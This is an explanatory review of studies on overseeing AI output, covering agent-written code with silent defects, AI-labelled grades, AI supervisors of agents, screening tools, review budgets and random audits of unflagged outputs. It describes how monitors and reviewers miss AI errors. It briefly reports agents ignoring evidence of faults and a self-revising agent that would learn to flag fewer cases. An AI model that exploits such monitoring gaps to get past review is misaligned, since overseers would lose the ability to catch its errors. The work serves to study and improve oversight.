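In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. A coding agent wrote each program, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it on new examples or question the agent. The program had to pass a set of automatic checks before the participant could submit it. In two of the tasks, the agent's program was correct. In two others, it had an obvious fault that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but still passed the checks. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

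One silent defect was in a billing program that should have added approved charges, subtracted refunds and ignored cancellations, but ignored refunds too. Another was in a timetable program that should have merged classes in the same room only if they overlapped, but also merged them when one began exactly when the other ended. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing program, but only one of 12 fixed the timetable program. Their average confidence was similar, at 4.5 and 4.1 out of 5.

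Across all the tasks, people fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5.

People readily noticed the visible failures, but the study's design almost guaranteed this, because they could not hand in a program until it passed and the comment told them what was wrong. The study therefore shows how much people miss without a warning, but not how they would respond to a less obvious warning.

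### Why general checks missed the defects

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each of the 71 cases. In 65 of them, people did some checking beyond the compulsory checks, so carelessness does not explain most of the misses.

| What the person did | Cases | Defect fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 | No |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 | No |
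| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 | No |
| Produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it | 5 | No |
| Recognised the defect and failed to fix it | 4 | No |
| Recognised the defect through a relevant check and fixed it | 26 | Yes |
| Fixed it without a targeted test | 2 | Yes |

A general check repeats conditions under which the program already works. In the billing task, the program handled the supplied example correctly and would also have passed a new test with a cancelled charge. To expose the defect, someone had to enter a charge and an equal refund for the same person. The total should then be zero, but the faulty program would return the full charge. Asking the agent to "check the code" could not replace choosing that test, because it left the agent to decide what might be wrong.

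People who produced evidence of the defect then fixed it in 26 of 35 cases, while those who produced none fixed it in two of 36. Skill may explain part of this difference, since a good programmer is more likely both to choose the right test and to fix the defect. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

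People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Repairs take time, so this difference does not show that a longer review would have caught more defects.

After the first three of six tasks, the researchers showed participants how their programs had actually done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but their checks more often led them to recognise the defect. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Average confidence barely changed.

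A visible failure may also make people more alert for a short time. People fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of the 11 that came after an intervening correct program. Before the visible failure, they had fixed about 39% of silent defects, so a return to their usual level of attention should have brought the rate down to about that level, not to 9%. The 11 cases came from only six people, so the low figure may be partly chance.

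AI agents also have trouble with errors that look plausible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with faulty tools, in which agents reported obvious errors 91% of the time but wrong values that looked reasonable only 59% of the time. The paper also analyzes 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, there was evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of the runs with such evidence, no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, so the figures from this analysis depend on its reading of the records.

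### What experienced developers inspect

The coding tasks were short and had no consequences, and most participants were not advanced programmers. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers used coding agents at work, most of them several times a week, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers did not measure how many errors the developers missed.

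The reviewers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They restricted what it could do, agreed on a plan with it and divided the work into small tasks. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly. Afterwards they looked at the changed files, the test results and the agent's summary, and mostly skipped its reasoning and intermediate steps.

How closely the developers read the code depended on what it was for. One developer working on a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Even developers who read carefully had to start again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else.

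Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four rules of thumb that developers used to shorten the review. Some judged the work by the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. This can catch a bad design early, but it misses any point where the code departs from a good design.

Many relied on test results, the shortcut that failed in the experiment with silent defects. One developer proposed making people fully responsible for the tests and ignoring the code altogether. That would move human judgment to an earlier stage, but the tests would catch the billing error only if somebody had thought to include a refund.

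Developers also skimmed file lists, function names and summaries. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it is unlikely to reveal the timetable defect, where the program used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

The fourth rule was to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects, which is where a reviewer is least likely to recognise a mistake. One person had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Though they had read every line, they admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence if the agents' errors are correlated, as they were in Kohli's panel of nine models.

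### The same wrong grade with two labels

Unlike the developer working in Go, the 1,339 teachers in Greece recruited for *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) had a clear standard for judging the work. Each saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were right, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, one was right, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

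The researchers also chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI. In ordinary work, teachers might miss more of an AI's errors because it grades longer essays or makes subtler mistakes. Here, the exercise and the wrong grade were the same under both labels, and random assignment made the two groups of teachers similar on average. Any difference between the groups beyond chance must therefore come from the label.

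The outcome was how far the teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the suggested grade would be three points off.

| Suggested grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the grade was too harsh, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points (22%) after adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. Without adjustment, the average increase was 0.20 points (about 14%). The 95% interval for the adjusted effect is 0.10 to 0.50 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

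The 22% is an increase in an average distance, which can grow either because more teachers leave the grade alone or because they all change it by less. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the result as a lower likelihood of correction, but the figure does not mean that 22% fewer teachers corrected the grade.

The label had no significant effect when grades were too lenient. The interval, −0.63 to +0.41 points, is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. But in a combined analysis, the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient grades.

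The label explains only a small part of the teachers' errors. Even when they believed a colleague had given the harsh grade, their grades were 1.4 points from the fair one, nearly half the original error. They may have moved their grades toward the suggested one regardless of its source. Some may also have thought the work deserved something other than two points per right answer. Every teacher saw a suggested grade, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

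Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign of a competent AI. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Teachers rated the grader only after choosing their own grade, and on average they rated the AI as less able than a colleague even when the grade was harsh. The effect appeared larger among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, but some of these differences could be due to chance.

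The list of right and wrong answers made the fair grade easy to find, which helped isolate the effect of the label. Real grading is more ambiguous and has consequences for students, whereas these teachers were completing a survey that took about seven minutes.

### AI supervisors and the cost of false alarms

Neither of these experiments penalised unnecessary corrections. Dissanayake and colleagues scored whether people fixed planted defects, and every suggested grade in the teacher experiment was wrong, so teachers had no correct grades to change. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used AI models as supervisors and counted both the damage they prevented and their false alarms.

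In the simulation, an agent does office work for an online retailer, such as paying refunds and handling product recalls. Before each action that the agent cannot undo, a supervisor sees the work so far and decides whether to let it proceed, without knowing whether the run will fail. The supervisor can intervene once per run by replacing the agent's next action. The agent then continues alone.

To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restore the simulation to that moment. They let the agent continue five times after the supervisor's action and five times after its own original action. The score is

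success rate after the intervention − success rate after the original action − 5 points.

If the agent succeeds 80% of the time after the intervention and 20% of the time without it, the supervisor scores 80 − 20 − 5 = 55. An intervention that doesn't change the success rate scores −5, and a supervisor who never intervenes scores zero.

| Supervisor | Average score | Improvement on failing runs | Interventions on failing runs | False alarms |
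|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |

The improvement column does not include the 5-point deduction. Only three of the ten pairs of supervisors had a statistically significant difference in average score, and the top two supervisors were not one of those pairs.

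All five supervisors intervened on nearly every failing run, so they differed mainly in how useful their interventions were. On failing runs, 81% of GPT-6.1 Sol's interventions made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. GPT-6.1 Sol also tended to intervene early, which left the agent free to make the same mistake later. When it saw the whole run and knew the run had failed, its correction improved the agent's success rate by 45.2 points instead of 30.6. The other three supervisors that took both tests showed no significant difference between them.

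Some failures were also much easier to repair than others. Canale and Soulis had 13 models suggest one correction for each failed run after it ended. The corrections raised the agent's success rate by an average of 73.5 points when it had left out a refund and an email, but by only 13.4 points when it had made three or more kinds of mistake.

These supervisors intervened far more reliably than people fixed silent defects, but the two results are not directly comparable. The tasks differed, and a supervisor had to make a separate decision at each of the about 17 irreversible actions in an average run. Also, 71% of the runs were heading for failure, so suspicion was usually justified.

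False alarms did almost no harm in the simulation beyond the 5-point charge, but that charge matters more when failures are rare. GPT-6 Luna gained 27.9 points per failing run, net of the charge. It lost an average of 1.6 points per good run, assuming its interventions had no other effect on those runs. At those rates, its supervision would lose more points than it saved if fewer than about 5% of runs were heading for failure.

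## Monitoring when only part of the output is reviewed

In Canale and Soulis's simulation, a supervisor reviewed every action the agent could not undo. Overseers of real systems often have time to review only a fraction of the output, and they miss every error in the rest. Choosing those outputs well can then catch more errors than improving the reviewers. But if overseers use a screening tool to choose, they also have to review some outputs it did not flag, because otherwise they won't find the errors it misses.

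### More output than time

*Flow-by-Flow* (August 2026) states the limit as a simple condition. If people have to review *V* outputs and each needs *L* minutes, a full review takes *VL* minutes. When only *C* minutes are available and *C* is less than *VL*, coverage is

*C* / (*VL*).

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs a week and each needs six minutes of review. A full review would take 100 hours, so a team with 25 hours has 25% coverage. It can review 250 outputs properly, give all 1,000 a minute and a half each, or do something in between. Nobody has calibrated the condition against real institutions, but *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices that less time per item makes review worse. After promotions that cut their hours per application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

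Whether to review a few outputs well or all of them briefly depends on how quickly reviewers find errors. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume that each extra minute catches fewer errors than the one before. In their model, the chance that an output still contains an undetected error after *r* minutes is

*p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞)e^(−*ar*),

where *p*₀ is the error rate before review, *p*∞ is the part that no amount of review removes, and *a* is the reviewer's skill.

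If *p*∞ is zero and six minutes of review catch 80% of errors, a minute and a half catches 33%. With 40 errors among the 1,000 outputs, spending a minute and a half on every output would catch about 13, while spending six minutes on each of a random quarter would catch 8. But this assumes that reviewers start finding errors immediately. If they need the first minute to understand what they are reading, the remaining 30 seconds would catch only about 6 errors, and reviewing fewer outputs for six minutes each would catch more.

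*Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that a short check can be worthwhile, at least when an AI reviews AI-written drafts. When the reviewer could look up only one line, it caught a third of the planted defects, because it picked the faulty line about twice as often as a random choice would. When it could decide how much to check, it almost always checked everything or nothing.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that when work is piling up, reviewers who want to keep it moving should check only the riskier outputs and spend less time on each. The errors they miss may create extra work later. If the team in the example catches 8 errors and each of the other 32 later takes two hours to repair, the repairs will take 64 hours, more than twice the team's weekly review time.

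A team may not notice from its own records that it has too little review time. If weekly output doubles to 2,000 items while the error rate and the 25 hours of review stay the same, the share of output reviewed halves. The team still finds 8 errors a week, but it misses 72 instead of 32.

Hiring more reviewers only postpones a shortage of review capacity. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones the shortage by 2.6 years. *Flow-by-Flow* therefore mainly proposes limiting how much work enters review, which means some work has to wait or is turned away.

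### Choosing which outputs to open

The team can also improve how it selects the 250 outputs to review. Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of the errors they see, and a screening tool selects a quarter of the outputs that contains 28 of the 40 errors.

| How the team picks 250 outputs | Errors among them | Caught at 80% recognition | Caught by perfect reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 8 | 10 |
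| With the screening tool | 28 | 22.4 on average | 28 |

Screening adds 14.4 errors to the catch of ordinary reviewers. Perfect recognition would add only 2 without screening and 5.6 with it.

Reviewers' ability to recognise errors matters more as they review more of the output. Suppose they cannot recognise a quarter of the 40 errors even when they see them, perhaps because spotting them takes specialist knowledge. Then they would catch at most 30, even if they reviewed everything. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this corresponds to a *p*₀ of 4% and a *p*∞ of 1%. More hours of review would not find the other ten, though a different reviewer or an automatic test might.

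A screening tool can also stop working without any obvious change in the AI. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions by topic under eight set-ups with different prompts and answer formats. Accuracy, measured against human coders, was between 68% and 70% in all eight. Yorke then applied to each set-up the same hypothetical rule that would send an output to a person if a score taken from the model's word probabilities was below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the set-up.

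In the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers, and the published figures imply that these included about two thirds of the errors. When the model reasoned before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9% and left about 372 of 378 errors unreviewed. This may have happened because the rule read the score from a point before the model's final answer. Even so, a developer who changed the prompt and checked only accuracy would not have noticed that almost nothing was being flagged for review.

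Even a good estimate of which outputs are wrong may not produce the best order of review. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. They compared ranking by risk alone with ranking by

risk × ease of repair × severity ÷ cost of review.

| Order of review | Wrong answers left unreviewed | Wrong answers left after repairs |
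|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Risk alone | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Risk, ease of repair and severity | 60.0% | 71.6% |

With 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, at least 60% of the wrong answers had to go unreviewed, so both rankings did about as well as possible at finding errors. But ranking by risk led to about 43 repairs and the fuller ranking to about 102. The fuller ranking favoured wrong numbers, which a reviewer can correct from the source table, and ranked answers that overstated the scope of a finding too low for any to be reviewed. It also left more of the severe errors unreviewed. No people took part, and an error counted as repairable if the source data supplied a definite correction. An overseer who can withdraw a bad answer without repairing it would have less reason to use the fuller ranking.

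### Detection and correction in a food benefits programme

In the example of 1,000 outputs, a screening tool and a reviewer can each miss an error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, November 2026) varies the probability of each kind of miss separately in a simulation. The simulated errors are wrong benefit payments, not wrong AI outputs, and the AI only helps people find them.

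SNAP helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Under a 2025 law, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to cover part of the cost of benefits. Chohlas-Wood used audited payment records from 2024 to simulate an extra review before payment. In these data, 26 states and the District of Columbia had error rates of 6% or more.

The simulation compares three ways to direct the review:

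- **Risk ranking.** A statistical model ranks cases by their chance of containing an error. Reviewers search the riskiest cases first, spending ten minutes on each category they check, such as earned income. Each check has a 50% chance of correcting the errors in that category.
- **AI flags.** An AI compares the documents in each case and points to specific discrepancies, such as a wage that differs from the pay stub. It flags 80% of the errors that it could detect from the file. Checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time.
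- **Combined.** Reviewers check all the flags, then search the cases that have none. They don't search flagged cases any further.

Risk ranking brought 25 of the 27 jurisdictions below 6%, AI flags brought 19, and the two combined brought 26. The AI could not flag errors that left no trace in the file, such as income from a job that an applicant never mentioned. Chohlas-Wood then separately varied the AI's detection rate and how often reviewers successfully corrected flagged errors.

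| Detection by the AI | Correction by reviewers | AI flags alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 19 | 26 |
| 60% | 80% | 17 | 25 |
| 100% | 80% | 21 | 27 |
| 80% | 60% | 17 | 24 |
| 80% | 100% | 21 | 27 |

When review relies on flags alone, poor detection and poor correction are equally harmful, because an error must be both detected and corrected. If one step succeeds 60% of the time and the other 80%, the chance of correcting a detectable error is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, whichever step is weaker.

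With the combined method, an error that the AI misses can get a second chance. If nothing else in the case has a flag, reviewers may still search it and correct the error half the time. The chance of correcting the error is then

detection × correction + (1 − detection) × 0.5.

Suppose a monitor flags possible errors for a reviewer, and an ordinary search corrects half of the errors the monitor misses. If the monitor detects 80% of errors and the reviewer corrects 80% of those flagged, 74% of all errors are corrected. That share falls to 68% if detection drops to 60%, and to 58% if correction drops to 60% instead. The drop in correction does more damage because nobody looks at a flagged case again after the reviewer fails to correct it, while the ordinary search can still find an error that was never flagged. A false flag can also do harm by removing a case from the ordinary search.

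The difference between 25 and 24 is a single jurisdiction, so the simulation is better evidence that this mechanism exists than of how large its effect is. The second chance also helps less if the errors an AI overlooks are hard for people to catch too, a possibility that Chohlas-Wood excludes by assuming that each check succeeds or fails independently.

Combined review could not reach the target in the District of Columbia, partly because it did not search flagged cases any further. A version that also searched the unflagged parts of those cases reached the target in all 27 jurisdictions, but it usually required more review outside the District.

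Flags also saved time by telling reviewers where to look. Among the jurisdictions where both methods reached the target, risk ranking typically took about seven times as much reviewer time as the combination. Even with a perfect list of which cases contained errors, risk ranking took about three times as much, because reviewers had to search each case to find the error. These savings depend on the assumed times and success rates, and no one has yet shown that an AI can flag SNAP errors this reliably.

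### When uneven review pays

Screening directs attention to particular outputs. An overseer may also need to divide checks among kinds of task, for example to learn how often an AI is wrong in each. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, build on a rule that makes the number of human checks for each task proportional to

√(*wA* / *c*),

where *w* is the task's importance, *c* is the cost of a check, and *A* is the variation in human answers that the AI's predictions leave unexplained.

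If two tasks are equally important and equally costly, but *A* is 4 for the first and 1 for the second, the first should get twice as many checks. With 300 checks in total, the combined uncertainty is then 4/200 + 1/100 = 0.030. An even split gives 4/150 + 1/150 = 0.033, and would need 333 checks to reach 0.030. If *A* were the same for both tasks, an even split would be best.

Overseers rarely know *A* in advance, so Ye and colleagues' method estimates it as the checks come in. To reach the same accuracy as an even split, it needed up to 22.7% fewer checks on artificial data, but at most 4.5% fewer on a real survey of 68 questions. The advantage was larger in constructed cases where importance, cost and difficulty all varied. The method estimates averages and does not find individual errors, but an overseer could use the averages to decide where to look for errors.

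*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning within a single piece of work. An AI assesses ten aspects of a research paper, and a person assesses only a few. Human judgments on three aspects (evidence, originality and significance) predicted the paper's average review score about as well as judgments on all ten. An AI had extracted these judgments from existing reviews, so no reviewer worked this way.

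The rule never selected ethics for human review. Fewer than 4% of past reviews had discussed it, so human judgments on ethics hardly varied and did little to predict scores. Tan and colleagues recommend choosing in advance some subjects that a person must always assess. Adding ethics to the human review required one more judgment per paper and barely changed prediction accuracy.

### When to step in during a long task

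Reviews can also be spread unevenly over time. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) models an agent that works in stages and gradually drifts away from what the person wants. The person can intervene only a few times. The parameter κ is the share of the error that remains in the reviewed work after the person intervenes, so a κ of 0.2 means the intervention removes 80% of the error.

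In a simple version, the error at each stage equals the number of stages since the last review. Over ten stages without review, the errors add up to 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. Reviews after stages 3, 6 and 9 divide the work into three stretches with errors of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 each, plus a final stage with an error of 1. The total is

18κ + 1,

or 4.6 if κ is 0.2 and 15.4 if κ is 0.8. Even the weaker reviewer removes more than two thirds of the error, because each review also puts the agent back on course. Luo and Ding assume that this happens however much error the reviewer leaves behind. A reviewer who doesn't notice that the agent has misunderstood the task would probably not put it back on course, and the benefit would be much smaller.

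If reviews take almost no effort, the best schedule spaces them nearly evenly. If later reviews take more effort because there is more to read, the early ones should be closer together, and if the effort rises steeply enough, all the reviews should come at the very start.

Luo and Ding tested different schedules of three reviews over ten stages of work, with AI models as the agent, the overseer and the judge of quality. On ten web pages, reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 led to an average score of 7.7 out of 10, compared with 7.6 for evenly spaced reviews, 6.6 for reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9, and 4.4 for no review. On 40 summaries of related research, the average score was about 5 under every schedule with reviews, but the late schedule required the most reading. These results are clearer evidence for reviewing early than for spacing reviews unevenly. The overseer had the design brief or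 the original published text to compare with the agent's work, so the experiments provide little evidence about reviewers who are unsure what the right answer is.

### Sampling what nobody flagged

In the example with the screening tool, 12 of the 40 errors are among the 750 outputs that nobody reviews. If the tool had missed 120 errors instead, the reviewers would have seen the same 250 outputs. Reviewing flagged outputs shows how often the tool raises false alarms, but not how many errors it misses.

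Reviewers who check only the cases an AI picks out won't see the ones it missed, and these can matter more than the cases it picked out by mistake. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines LinkedIn records that an AI had labelled for a statistical analysis. The AI missed about 21 cases for each one it picked out by mistake, and the misses caused an estimated 91% of the bias in the results (90% interval 57% to 99%).

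One-sided feedback can also make a system worse. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a credit-checking agent that revises its own rules. Analysts review every case it flags but only 5% of the cases it clears, so the feedback contains many false alarms and few misses. An agent that learned from this feedback alone would tend to flag fewer cases and miss more of those it should flag.

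The remedy is to review some unflagged outputs, chosen at random. For example, a second reader for the literature review *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) re-read 122 of the 591 papers that the first screening had excluded, and found that 7 belonged in the review. Weighted by category, the estimated rate of wrong exclusions was 4.5% (95% interval 0.7% to 8.4%). That implies about 21 more among the 469 papers nobody re-read, so the review had kept about 98.6% of the relevant papers its searches returned.

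This last figure also depends on how many relevant papers the review kept, as *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) points out for such audits in general. Missing 21 relevant papers is minor for a review that keeps about 1,500, but a review that keeps only 21 would have missed half of them.

Random audits detect common failures much more easily than rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of items would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 1.6% would fail, as among the 750 unflagged outputs, it takes about 286 random audits from a large pool to have the same chance.

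If the team checked 50 of the 750 outputs at random and its reviewers recognised 80% of errors, it would have only about an even chance of finding any of the 12 errors. If the tool had missed 120 errors, the team would find about six. Finding none would make a failure that large very unlikely, but the 750 outputs could still contain more than 50 errors.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports this problem in records of AI agents at work. The researchers aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records for each benchmark. Violations were so rare that the researchers had trouble finding 100 confirmed cases, and their estimates of how many violations the scanner caught were very uncertain. When a screen flags few records, people can check them all and use most of their time on the unflagged ones. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026)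 took this approach to police crash reports, using an AI to search a large random sample of the unflagged reports for missed cases.

Reviewing unflagged outputs as well can reveal kinds of error that the screening tool was not designed to find. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), people reviewed whole batches of conversations from a deployed AI agent that handled transactions. The automated judge could report only problems with intent, brand voice and personalisation. Half of the recurring problems that people confirmed were outside those categories, including problems with safety and with keeping track of what had already happened. *CARE* (2026), a system for monitoring customer-service agents, includes some exploratory cases in its reviews to find new kinds of failure. It treats its count of confirmed errors as a lower bound because the unreviewed cases may contain more.

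Random sampling still reveals only the errors that reviewers recognise. *Flow-by-Flow* recommends measuring how often they recognise errors by occasionally inserting known ones into the work and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 32 of 40, their recognition rate for planted errors is about 80%. The rate for the AI's own errors could be lower, because people can plant only errors they recognise as errors, and the AI may make some kinds that nobody in the organisation would recognise.
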